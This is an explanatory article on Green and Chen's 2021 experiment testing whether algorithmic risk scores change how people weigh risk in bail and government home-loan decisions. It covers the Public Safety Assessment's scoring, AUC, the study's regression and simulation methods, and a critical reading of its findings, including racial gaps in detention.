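# How algorithmic risk assessments change bail and government loan decisions

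## Bail decisions, government loans and the scores shown to decision-makers

A risk assessment is a statistical tool that estimates the chance of a bad outcome for one person, such as a missed court date, a rearrest or a loan default. The resulting risk score goes to a person who makes the decision. American judges see these scores when they set bail, and lenders see them when they consider credit applications. Governments have adopted these tools expecting that officials who know the risk more accurately will make better decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, directly tested that expectation with 2,140 laypeople acting as judges and lenders.

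### What a judge decides after an arrest

A judge decides, often in a few minutes, whether a person arrested in the United States waits for trial in jail or at liberty. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the choices open to judges in Utah into four categories. Under release on recognizance, the defendant promises to come back and deposits no money. Low cash bail and high cash bail both require the defendant to deposit a sum to get out. Remand keeps the defendant in jail with no chance to post bail. Judges can also attach conditions to a release, such as monthly check-ins with a case manager, drug tests, electronic monitoring or an order to stay away from a particular person.

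A fall in the use of cash bail does not necessarily mean that fewer people are in jail, because the judge's bail decision doesn't always determine whether a defendant is released. A defendant may be unable to afford even a low bail. One who owes no bail may still be held because of an earlier case, or because immigration officers want to begin deportation proceedings.

Courts want defendants to return for trial and to commit no crime in the meantime, and jail serves both aims. But it also deprives people of their liberty before any conviction, makes it harder for them to prepare a defence, and brings hardship to their families. Green and Chen cite research that links pretrial detention to longer prison sentences, sexual abuse and poorer job prospects. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, adds that people detained needlessly can lose their jobs and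 become more likely to be convicted.

The law favours release. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, courts may detain someone only when no conditions would give reasonable assurance against flight or a serious crime. But judges have wide discretion over what counts as reasonable. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and still disagree about whether to hold him, because they give different weight to that risk.

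### Lending to people whom banks turn away

Government home improvement loans involve a similar conflict. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs one such programme, Section 504 Home Repair, for rural homeowners. According to USDA's *Single Family Housing Repair Loans & Grants*, applicants must own and live in the house, have a low or very low income for their county, and be unable to get affordable credit elsewhere. They can borrow up to $40,000 over 20 years at a fixed 1%, or about $184 a month for the full amount.

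Under the rule about credit elsewhere, the programme is for people whom private lenders have refused or would charge more than they can afford. Borrowers must still repay the loan, so USDA looks at applicants' total debts relative to income. A private lender's guide, Rocket Mortgage's *What is the Section 504 Home Repair program?*, lists ability to repay and an acceptable credit history among the requirements. A loan officer who turned down everyone with a raised chance of default would keep losses small but defeat the programme's purpose, which is to help people stay in their homes and keep those homes in good repair. Ignoring the risk of default, however, would leave some poor households with debts they can't pay.

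Private lenders commonly score loan applicants, but Green and Chen knew of no government that did so for home improvement loans. This makes the loan half of their study more hypothetical than the bail half.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most important tool for understanding the evidence on bail. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, funded its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions use it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the complete scoring rules, which are short enough to work through by hand.

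The inputs are nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, collected without an interview. Each fact adds points towards one or more of three predictions: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. One example is a 21-year-old arrested for theft who has another charge pending, has one old misdemeanour conviction and missed a court date last year.

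| Factor | This defendant | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent (extra point if aged 20 or under) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
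| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

(For missed court and for violent arrest, a conviction of either kind adds one point, and a second kind adds nothing more.)

A conversion table turns the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. The third total becomes a violence flag, which is "yes" at four or more points and "no" below that. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to combine the three results into one number. It also forbids staff to calculate the results by hand, because they might make mistakes.

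An unproven pending charge counts for three points in predicting a new arrest, more than any other single fact. Without it, the young man's new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 3.

The scores then go into a grid that each jurisdiction draws up for itself, usually called a release conditions matrix. One score determines the row and the other the column, and the cell where they meet gives a recommendation. In the Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), scores of 4 for missed court and 5 for new arrest lead to Release Level 2 of three, which means court reminders, a check-in at least once a month, and further conditions if the judge wants them. Without the pending charge, the defendant would be at Level 1, with reminders and no check-ins. The grid of Tuolumne County, California (2024) puts the same pair of scores at Level 3. The City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making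 Matrix* puts them at Level 4 of five, and a violence flag would add another level.

The levels carry different conditions in different places, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The defendant's scores are identical in all three places, but the local view of how much supervision a given risk calls for differs, and officials have written that view into the grid before any judge sees the case. A recommendation therefore already reflects some weighing of risk against other considerations, unlike a score alone.

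Local matrices also differ on financial conditions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes the PSA's rules, says that no matrix should recommend cash bail or any other financial condition. It also opposes including detention, because the law requires a separate hearing and strong protections for the defendant. Montana nonetheless lets judges add a secured financial condition at Level 3, except for minor offences, and at other levels if the charge is serious or violent or the PSA's violence flag is present.

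The judge sees a printout or a computer file. In the version Imai and colleagues describe, it lists the scores, the nine inputs, the events in the criminal record behind them, and the recommendation. Some jurisdictions also include success rates. Montana's grid shows that 70% of defendants with a missed-court score of 4 came to court, and that 57% of those with a new-arrest score of 5 had no new arrest. The judge may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override.

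### Points formulas and learned models

Researchers derived the PSA's weights from past cases, and new cases don't change those weights until someone revises the tool. A defence lawyer can use the published tables to check every point in a score.

Green and Chen built a different sort of tool for their experiment. They used the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial to train a model to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Their method, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model used five facts: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and whether the person had ever missed court. Its output was a single percentage covering both outcomes, in steps of ten, without a recommendation. The model has no table of points,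 so anyone who wants to know why a defendant got 40% has to run it again with the facts changed.

One might expect the learned model to predict much better. It doesn't, at least on the usual measure.

### What an AUC of 0.67 means

That measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one defendant who went on to miss court or be rearrested, and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave the first of them the higher score, with a tie counted as half:

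AUC = P(score of failure > score of success) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

An AUC (area under the curve) of 0.5 means a model ranks people by risk no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Green and Chen's bail model reached 0.67 and their loan model 0.69. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) performs similarly. In the county studies that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* summarises, its new-arrest scale scored 0.61 in Pierce County, Washington, 0.65 in Fulton County, Georgia, and 0.68 in Thurston County, Washington. People in the field call values like 0.65 and 0.68 "good".

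Of 100 released defendants, suppose 30 will miss court or have a new arrest, roughly the share in Green and Chen's data. There are 2,100 ways to pair one of the 30 with one of the other 70. At an AUC of 0.67, the tool ranks the riskier defendant higher in about 1,400 of those pairs and lower in about 700, with ties split evenly. Coin tosses would get about 1,050 right. The score is therefore better than chance, but a judge who used it to decide which of two such defendants was safer to release would be wrong about a third of the time.

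The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Halving every percentage a tool produces would not change its AUC. Judging the size of the risk requires the outcomes at each score, and these show that the highest scores are less alarming than they sound. In Montana, 46% of defendants with the highest new-arrest score had no new arrest. In a report by the New Jersey courts, 53% of people with the highest score, 6, faced new charges, compared with 9% of people with a score of 1.

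A bare number or label can hide the actual probability behind it. The Appeal gives the example of the federal courts' pretrial tool, which sorts defendants into five levels. Fewer than 20% of people at level 5 are charged with a new offense while on release, though a reader might guess that the level means a chance of 80% or more.

All these figures come from people whom judges released, because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have come to court.

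### The assumption that a better estimate makes a better decision

Judges and officials who favour risk assessments generally argue that a human still makes the decision, using the score as information. Green and Chen trace this argument to two state supreme court rulings and to the New Jersey courts' 2017 report on that state's criminal justice reform. Both rulings concern sentencing, which sets the punishment for people already found guilty, so they apply to bail only by analogy.

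In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld a six-year sentence with two years suspended. The trial judge had mentioned the defendant's high assessment score when imposing it. The court held that assessment tools "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision, and it quoted research indicating that such tools predict risk more accurately than officers' judgment. Case Clips (2010) reports another ruling from the time, in which the same court said the tool's function was to "supplement and enhance a judge's evaluation, weighing, and application" of the other evidence.

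The Wisconsin Supreme Court was warier in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its workings secret. His pre-sentence report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether anyone goes to prison, but the trial judge cited them when he ruled out probation. The justices allowed this use of the scores, with cautions, because other factors supported the sentence and the scores had not determined it. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

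Both courts treated prediction as only part of the decision. The Wisconsin justices wrote that sentencing has several purposes and that only some of them concern reoffending. But both courts assumed that a judge can consider a score as one more piece of information without changing the weight given to everything else. The safeguard in *Loomis* depends heavily on this assumption, since it relies on the judge's own account of how much the score mattered.

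A better estimate may also not be enough because, as Imai and colleagues point out, a risk score predicts what happens if the court does not intervene, not what an intervention would change. Cash bail might prevent a new arrest for one defendant, make no difference to a second and make a third more likely to commit a crime, and all three could have the same score.

In a shared 2018 statement that Green and Chen cite, more than 100 civil rights groups warned that the tools' emphasis on risk would prompt judges to treat defendants more harshly. This could happen even with a perfectly accurate score, because seeing the score could lead judges to give risk more weight. A judge who privately guesses that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court might release him, but might not if "30%" is printed at the top of the file.

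## How one experiment separated estimates of risk from the weight given to risk

Suppose that 40% of people would jail a certain defendant after reading his file, and that 50% would jail him if the file also showed a risk score of 40%. The score could have changed decisions in two ways. It may have raised people's estimate of the risk from 30% to 40% without changing how they treat a 40% risk. Or it may have left their estimate unchanged but made them give the risk more weight. The two effects can also cancel out. If a score lowers people's estimates but makes them give risk more weight, they may jail the same number of defendants as before, and researchers who looked only at decisions would conclude that the score had no effect.

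Court records can't show whether a risk score changes a judge's estimate of risk or the weight the judge gives to that risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, point out that nobody can observe a judge's private estimate. Researchers can't easily infer it from the decision either, because the decision usually reflects other considerations too. Earlier experiments with law students and judges didn't measure these estimates and compared only decisions made with and without a score. Green and Chen set out to measure both estimates and decisions.

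### Four possible effects of a score

Green and Chen divide a decision into two stages. A person first reads the facts and forms a view of the risk, then weighs that perceived risk against other things, such as the defendant's liberty. A score might affect the first stage, the second, both or neither.

| | Weighing of risk unchanged | Weighing of risk changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimates unchanged** | The situation without a score | Implausible, because earlier studies found that scores do move estimates |
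| **Estimates changed** | What supporters of risk scores assume | What Green and Chen expected |

A more accurate score leads to better-informed decisions if it changes only people's estimates of risk. If it also changes how much weight they give to risk, it shifts the balance between safety and liberty without any legislature having voted for the change, and that may undo the benefit of better estimates. Green and Chen expected people to give risk more weight, partly because earlier research had found that people prompted to think about risk become less willing to take risks.

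### Deciding and predicting

In May 2020, the researchers recruited 2,685 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They analysed responses from the 2,140 who finished and passed comprehension and attention checks, 1,040 in the bail setting and 1,100 in the loan setting. Most were white and male, and about 82% had a college degree.

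The experiment randomly assigned each participant to a setting (bail or government loans), to see risk scores or not, and to one of two tasks. Three quarters of participants each decided whether to release or detain 30 defendants, or whether to approve or reject 30 loan applicants. The other quarter each predicted the chance of a bad outcome for 40 people, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the bail setting, this works out to roughly 390 participants making decisions without a score and 390 with one, and about 130 making predictions in each condition.

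All participants began with a tutorial that explained what to consider in such decisions, including factors other than risk. Those who would see scores also learned what the tool predicted, what data it was based on and how accurate it was. They were told they could use the predictions however they liked.

All participants received $3, and those who made predictions could earn up to $1 more for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a bad outcome as 1 and a good one as 0, and lower scores earn more. Someone who believes the risk is 30% would score an average of 0.21 by answering 30%, 0.25 by answering 50%, and 0.30 by answering 0%, so people earn the most on average by stating what they believe. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human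 Decisions*, explain that a payment rule with this property, called a proper scoring rule, lets researchers treat the answers as people's real beliefs.

Participants earned no bonus for their decisions, since there is no correct answer to whether a 30% risk justifies jail. By the standard that Hullman and colleagues set, a randomised comparison like this one can show that a score changed people's decisions, but it can't show that the decisions were bad if nobody told participants what would count as a good one. Green and Chen partly acknowledge this problem by putting "accuracy" in quotation marks when they apply the word to decisions.

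### The profiles and the two tools

Participants in each setting saw profiles drawn from the same 300 real people. Each bail profile listed the five facts the tool used and the defendant's race and gender, which the tool ignored. Green and Chen drew the 300 defendants from records they had kept out of the training data. To protect privacy, they used only defendants who shared all seven displayed facts with at least two others in the full dataset, which excluded the most unusual cases.

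The bail tool was the boosted-tree model described earlier. For loans, Green and Chen applied the same method to 45,218 home improvement loans from Lending Club, a company through which individuals lend to one another. Borrowers defaulted on about 17% of those loans. The model used seven facts that participants also saw: the applicant's income, credit score band and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, monthly instalment and length. The loan data did not include race, so Green and Chen could test whether scores affect Black and white people differently only in the bail setting.

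Neither tool recommended a decision, so participants had nobody else's view of acceptable risk to copy, unlike judges who see the Public Safety Assessment's proposed action. Any change in how participants weighed risk therefore came from seeing the estimate and reading about the tool.

### One group's estimates stand in for another's

Green and Chen chose not to ask every participant for both a prediction and a decision, which would have been the most direct method, because a request for a percentage makes a person think about risk, even without a score on the page. The request would have prompted the participants who were supposed to decide without any prompting.

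The researchers used other people's predictions to estimate how risky the decision-makers thought each defendant was. They used the average prediction from people who saw no risk score for those who decided without one, and the average from people who saw the score for those who decided with it. Each average came from about 18 predictions. Individual predictions typically varied by about 22 percentage points around the average, so the average had a standard error of about 5 points.

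Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, did ask the same people, also from Mechanical Turk, both to estimate the chance that an offender would be rearrested and then to predict yes or no. Showing participants the tool's estimate had no substantial effect on how they turned their own estimates into yes-or-no answers. That might mean that the weight people give to risk is stable, or that naming a percentage had drawn everyone's attention to risk, as Green and Chen feared. The participants were also predicting an arrest, so they had no reason to weigh liberty or hardship against the risk.

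The experiment used one group's predictions to stand in for the private risk estimates of another group, who made decisions. The people who predicted were paid for accuracy, and following the score was a good way to be accurate. The people who decided had no such incentive, so the score may have changed their estimates less. Green and Chen accept this possibility but argue that it can't explain their loan results, because the score made rejection more likely for almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell. For changes in estimated risk to explain those rejections, the score would have had to raise the deciders' estimates while lowering the predictors' estimates.

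### Reading the intercept and the slope

Green and Chen then estimated how the chance of a negative decision (jail or a rejected loan) depended on perceived risk. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the probability of a negative decision, the central equation is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × risk + *c* × score + *d* × risk × score

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. "Risk" is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, so a 30% risk counts as 3. "Score" is 1 if the participant saw the tool's estimate and 0 otherwise. The full model also accounts for some participants being harsher than others, some profiles attracting more negative decisions than their risk would suggest, and possible changes in participants as they work through the 30 cases.

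Without a score, the equation reduces to *a* + *b* × risk. The intercept, *a*, is how harsh people are when they see no risk, and the slope, *b*, is how quickly they become harsher as the risk rises. The other two terms, with coefficients *c* and *d*, measure how the score changes this response to risk. If *c* and *d* are both zero, people treat a 30% risk the same way whether or not they saw a score, so the score can only have changed their estimates of risk.

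Invented numbers show what other values would mean. Take *a* = −3 and *b* = 0.6.

| Perceived risk | No score | Higher intercept (*c* = 0.7, *d* = 0) | Lower intercept, steeper slope (*c* = −1.2, *d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% jailed | 38% jailed | 18% jailed |
| 60% | 65% jailed | 79% jailed | 77% jailed |

A higher intercept with the same slope doubles the odds of jail at every level of risk, which means people have become more risk-averse. A lower intercept with a steeper slope means they have become more sensitive to risk. They are more lenient towards defendants who seem safe and harsher towards those who seem dangerous, and in this example the switch comes at 40%. A steeper slope alone would not produce any leniency, because people would be harsher at every risk above zero.

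### How the slope could mislead

The regression uses average estimates of risk, but each person acts on their own estimate. Suppose everybody jails a defendant whose risk they put at 50% or more, and the average estimate for one defendant is 60%. If individual estimates vary by about 22 points around that average, about 67% of people will jail him. If a score halves the variation, about 82% will, even though the average estimate and everybody's rule are the same. For a defendant with an average estimate of 40%, the jailing rate would fall by the same amount, so the regression would find a steeper slope.

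Scores probably bring people's estimates closer together. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, people gave their own estimate before seeing the tool's. Their estimates were on average 18.8 points from the tool's before they saw it and 13.3 points after. Green and Chen don't include this effect among the four rival explanations they consider in their appendix. It could explain some increase in sensitivity to risk, but not why people would become harsher at every level of risk.

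The method also assumes that decision-makers have something like a percentage in mind, which they may not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on judges' bail decisions in which a simple two-factor rule gave the best fit for about three quarters of the participants. A person might likewise reject the weakest quarter of loan applicants without estimating how likely any of them is to default. The people making predictions could then learn from a score that defaults are rarer than they had thought. Their estimates would fall while rejections stayed the same, and the regression would show greater risk aversion. The reply about estimates moving in opposite directions doesn't address this possibility, because someone who only ranks applicants doesn't form estimates.

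### Simulating the missing case

To measure how much harm or good came from a change in the weight people gave to risk, Green and Chen needed to compare people's decisions with those they would have made if scores had changed only their estimates of risk. No participants provided that comparison, because those who saw no score used their usual estimates and weighting, and seeing a score could have changed both.

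The researchers therefore combined results from the two groups to simulate a case in which the score changed only people's risk estimates. They first fitted formulas that predicted the average risk estimate for a profile from its facts, separately for people who had and had not seen a score. They then fitted formulas that predicted the share of negative decisions from perceived risk and the same facts, again separately for each group. Finally, they took the estimate predicted for people who had seen a score and put it into the decision formula for people who had not.

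The researchers applied the formulas to 4,375 defendants and 4,231 loan applicants whose records they had kept out of training, excluding the 600 people in the experiment. The formulas gave each defendant a probability of jail and each applicant a probability of rejection. A computer then drew an outcome for each person from that probability, and repeated the draws for the whole group 1,000 times. The estimated effect of the new weighting is the difference between the simulation in which only the estimates of risk changed and the one in which the weight given to risk changed too.

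To test the formulas, Green and Chen removed one of the original 300 profiles at a time, refitted the formulas and predicted the result for the missing profile. The predicted rate of negative decisions was wrong by an average of 5.9 percentage points for bail and 7.3 for loans, with errors in both directions that roughly balanced out. The formulas are therefore accurate enough for comparing large groups. But the 1,000 repetitions only redraw outcomes from fixed probabilities, and don't include the uncertainty in the formulas. A difference of one or two percentage points between simulated worlds is therefore less certain than it appears from the close agreement between the runs.

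The loan simulation also has to extrapolate further than the bail simulation. Seeing a score lowered the average estimate of default risk by 14 points, so the simulation applies the formula for decisions made without a score to many estimates lower than most of those used to derive it.

### A repeat of the pilot study

The main experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which might have changed who worked on Mechanical Turk or how they felt about risk. Green and Chen had run a bail-only pilot with 240 people in December 2019. Just before the main study, they repeated it with 250 people and the same 100 defendants.

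The results were nearly the same in both rounds. The average risk predictions for the defendants had a correlation of 0.94 between rounds, and the detention rates had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The relationship between perceived risk and detention did not differ detectably. People in the second round reacted slightly less to earlier convictions and missed court dates when predicting risk. The repeat is good evidence that the bail results are stable among similar people doing the same task. However, any flaw in the method would have affected both rounds, and the experiment was not repeated for loans.

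### Laypeople, short files and private loans

Green and Chen say their main limitation is that they studied laypeople. They expect experts to differ, particularly because a judge may see a score as a threat to professional independence. But they also cite research in which judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as everyone else. Fogliato and colleagues think judges would predict rearrest much as their participants did, but they are less sure that judges would make similar decisions, since judges have to consider much more than risk. Green and Chen's participants did at least make decisions, after reading about the competing aims.

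Nobody went to jail because of those decisions, and no participant had to answer for a release that ended in a crime. Participants also worked quickly, taking an average of 19 minutes for the tutorial, two surveys and 30 or 40 profiles. Fogliato and colleagues timed participants in their own study and found that half of the assessments took 10 seconds or less. Green and Chen point out that real bail decisions often take only a few minutes, but that is still many times longer than 10 seconds.

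A score printed as a percentage beneath seven facts is probably more prominent than it would be in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants in such experiments see only consistent and relevant facts, while judges face a much messier mix of police reports, victims' statements and other material. Participants in this experiment also had only two options, so those worried by a high score could only choose jail. A judge with the same worry can release the defendant with monthly check-ins or electronic monitoring.

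The loan setting is further from real life. The average Lending Club borrower in the data earned about $95,000 a year, had a "good" credit score of about 708, and paid 13% interest. USDA's loans are for people who can't get affordable credit elsewhere, but every borrower in the Lending Club data had found a private lender. Participants were asked to imagine being officials who help poor households, yet they read about people who mostly weren't poor and may have found these applicants easier to reject.

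## What the experiment found in bail and in loan decisions

Participants who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions in both settings, but their decisions didn't simply follow the new predictions. Green and Chen conclude that the scores also changed how much weight participants gave to risk, making them more sensitive to risk when deciding bail and more risk-averse when deciding loans.

| | Bail, no score | Bail, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
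|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Actual bad outcomes among the 300 people | 36.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Prediction quality (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

### What the scores did to predictions

Seeing the tool's risk score lowered participants' average risk estimate for 54% of defendants and 92% of loan applicants. Prediction quality, which is one minus the Brier score, rose in both settings but remained modest. Even with the tool's help, participants did worse than if they had answered 40% for every defendant, which would have given a prediction quality of about 0.77, and 20% for every loan applicant, which would have given about 0.87.

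The scores also changed how participants weighed particular facts. A past failure to appear in court added 28 points to the average estimate of a defendant's risk without a score, but 20 points with one. Compared with a drug charge, a violent charge raised estimates by 3 points without a score and lowered them by about 4 with one. Participants without a score ignored age, while those with one gave older defendants slightly lower estimates.

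In the loan setting, people who weren't shown a score barely distinguished between applicants. An interest rate ten points higher raised their estimate of the chance of default by only 3 points, and being in the best credit band lowered it by 9 points. Most estimates started near 40% and stayed fairly close to it. When people were shown a score, the starting point dropped sharply and the same difference in interest rates added 8 points.

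### Bail: fewer detentions and a steeper response to risk

The fall in detention from 44.5% to 42.1% is small but statistically significant. Green and Chen put more emphasis on the fitted relation between perceived risk and detention. With risk measured in units of ten percentage points, it is:

Without a score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60 × risk

With a score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87 × risk

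Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplies the odds of detention by 1.82 without a score and by 2.39 with one. Take a defendant whose perceived risk is 30%. The first equation gives −2.74 + 0.60 × 3 = −0.94, which converts to a 28.1% chance of detention. The second gives −1.27, or 21.8%. For a defendant at 60%, the chance of detention rises from 70.2% without a score to 78.8% with one. (These percentages come from the unrounded coefficients.)

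The two lines cross where −2.74 + 0.60 × risk equals −3.88 + 0.87 × risk, which is at 1.14 ÷ 0.27 = 4.2 units, or a perceived risk of about 42%. Participants with a score were more lenient than the others below that point and harsher above it. The average defendant was slightly below it, at 38.9%, which helps to explain why detention fell overall even though those with a score reacted more strongly to risk.

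A different explanation is that the score made people more confident in their estimates. Someone who distrusts her own guess of 60% may hesitate to act on it until a tool gives a similar number. Green and Chen concede that this would produce the pattern seen in bail, but they offer three replies. First, greater confidence can't explain the loan results, where rejection became more likely at every level of risk, so it probably doesn't explain bail either. Second, participants who saw a score did not report more confidence on a seven-point scale. Third, the practical effect would be the same, since perceived risk would still have gained influence over who goes to jail.

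The first reply is weak because the score had different effects in the two settings, and Green and Chen say they don't know why. The second relies on people's reports about their own thinking, but Green and Chen argue elsewhere in the paper that participants didn't notice how the score had affected them. The third is right about outcomes. But a person who relies more on a better estimate hasn't necessarily changed her mind about how much liberty is worth, and the paper's warning about an undebated change in policy depends on her having done so. The bail result is therefore good evidence that perceived risk and detention became more closely linked, but weaker evidence about why.

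### The racial gap in detention

Detention fell for both Black and white defendants, but it fell slightly more for white defendants.

| | Perceived risk, no score | Perceived risk, with score | Actual bad outcomes | Detained, no score | Detained, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 41.7% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| White defendants | 38.4% | 35.7% | 30.6% | 38.7% | 35.9% |

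Perceived risk fell by a statistically significant amount for white defendants but not for Black defendants. Participants had overestimated the risk for both groups, but more so for white defendants, so correcting their estimates towards the recorded outcomes helped white defendants more. Those outcomes include arrests, and Green and Chen attribute Black Americans' higher recorded risk of arrest to past and present discrimination. Predictions can therefore match the recorded outcomes more closely and still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

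Participants responded more strongly to perceived risk when they saw a score, which widens the gap in detention rates further. Two defendants with perceived risks of 35.7% and 40.7%, the average estimates that participants made with a score, illustrate this. If participants weighed risk as they did without a score, the fitted equation gives detention rates of 35.5% and 42.6%, a gap of about 7 points. If they weighed it as they did with a score, the rates are 31.6% and 41.6%, a gap of 10 points. The rate falls for both defendants, but by nearly four points for the one with the lower perceived risk and by one point for the other.

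It is less clear how much the gap widened in the experiment itself. Green and Chen report that the overall disparity grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points, but the average detention rates in the table differ by 9.0 points without a score and 9.6 with one. Green and Chen don't explain the discrepancy. The most likely reason is that the two calculations weight defendants differently. Each participant saw a random selection of defendants, so some defendants received more decisions than others. A rate pooled over all decisions gives those defendants more weight than the averages in the table, which count every defendant once.

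The gap widened by 1.6 points on one calculation and by 0.6 points on the other. Green and Chen give no significance test for either change. With about 11,700 bail decisions in each condition, chance alone could easily move the gap by a point or more, so the results are compatible with a wider gap but don't establish one.

The simulation provides stronger support. The racial gap was 5.6 points when only the risk estimates changed and 7.5 points when the weighing of risk changed too. The changed weighing reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, a difference of 1.9 points, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The simulated gaps are smaller than the observed ones partly because the simulation used a more typical group of released defendants, while the 300 in the experiment were riskier than average.

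Green and Chen's general conclusion, that changes in weighing "counteracted the potential benefits" of better predictions, fits this result poorly. In the bail simulation, better estimates alone barely changed detention rates, and the changed weighing produced the whole reduction. Someone who mainly wanted to keep people out of jail might welcome that effect, while someone who cared most about racial equality might not.

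The simulation may also overstate how much of the fall in detention came from the change in weighing. In the central equation, lowering a typical defendant's perceived risk from 40.6% to 38.9%, with no change in weighing, cuts the chance of detention from 42.5% to 40.0%. This drop is about as large as the whole fall in the experiment. The simulation's decision formula also includes age, criminal record and other facts that overlap with perceived risk, which probably leaves less of the decision for perceived risk to explain.

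### Loans: lower estimates and just as many rejections

In the loan decisions, participants who saw a score thought default was much less likely than those who didn't (24.3% against 38.5%), yet they did not approve more loans. They rejected 23.1% of applicants, compared with 22.1% among participants without a score, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Green and Chen's explanation is that two large effects cancelled out. Their fitted equations are:

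Without a score: log odds of rejection = −4.15 + 0.60 × risk

With a score: log odds of rejection = −3.41 + 0.65 × risk

The higher starting point in the second equation multiplies the odds of rejection by 2.09. The difference between the slopes is too small to distinguish from zero. At a perceived risk of 30%, a typical participant would reject 8.7% of applicants when shown no score and 18.8% when shown one.

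The cancellation is easy to follow for a typical participant judging a typical applicant:

| | Perceived risk | Weighing of risk | Log odds | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 38.5% | Old | −1.84 | 14% |
| Only the estimate changes | 24.3% | Old | −2.69 | 6% |
| Estimate and weighing both change | 24.3% | New | −1.83 | 14% |

The lower estimate reduces the log odds of rejection by 0.85, and the new weighing raises them by 0.86. On its own, the lower estimate would have cut rejections by more than half.

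These percentages are lower than the 22% in the experiment because they describe a typical participant, who rejects fewer people than participants do on average. A participant one standard deviation harsher than typical would reject 34% of such applicants, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient would reject 5%. The average of those two rates is about 20%, which is higher than the typical participant's 14%.

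The claim that participants became harsher "at all levels" of perceived risk also depends on extending the fitted lines a long way. Of the estimates made with a score, 97.3% were below 46%. Few applicants would have had average estimates near zero without a score, so the comparison there relies on the shape of the equation. Even at 30%, the equations compare different sorts of applicant, because an estimate of 30% marked someone as riskier than most when participants saw a score and as safer than most when they didn't.

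### Changes for individual defendants and applicants

Green and Chen also checked whether the decision about each person changed along with that person's perceived risk. When perceived risk fell, only 59.3% of defendants became less likely to be detained, and only 52.0% of loan applicants became less likely to be rejected. Across all 300 people in each setting, a one-point larger fall in perceived risk went with only a 0.23-point larger fall in detention and a 0.42-point larger fall in rejection. They conclude that decisions were "relatively insensitive" to changes in predictions.

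Chance variation can explain much of this apparent insensitivity. Each average estimate has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 7 points. Green and Chen's effect sizes imply that the measured changes in perceived risk had a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points in both settings. Chance error therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the variance in these changes for bail and nearly two thirds for loans.

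Errors in an explanatory variable make its relation with the outcome look weaker. If decisions had moved one for one with estimates, errors of this size would have reduced the measured coefficients to about 0.25 in bail and 0.35 in loans, close to the 0.23 and 0.42 that Green and Chen found. The low coefficients therefore don't show that people ignored changes in their estimates when making decisions.

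The average change in the loan setting is harder to dismiss as random error. Random error in the estimates for individual applicants can obscure the relation between changes in perceived risk and changes in rejection, but it can't make the average estimate fall by 14 points while the rejection rate stays the same. On the fitted line, an applicant whose perceived risk stayed the same would have become about 7 points more likely to be rejected.

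### Green and Chen's other replies

One objection is that the score might have influenced people who made predictions more than people who made decisions. Green and Chen reply that rejections increased for almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell, but this treats every measured increase as real. Each applicant received only about 41 decisions in each condition, so chance alone would typically move an individual rejection rate by about 9 percentage points. If the score had no effect on how likely the deciders were to reject anyone, about half of the applicants would still show an increase. We would therefore expect a result of "almost half" if the deciders' risk estimates had not changed.

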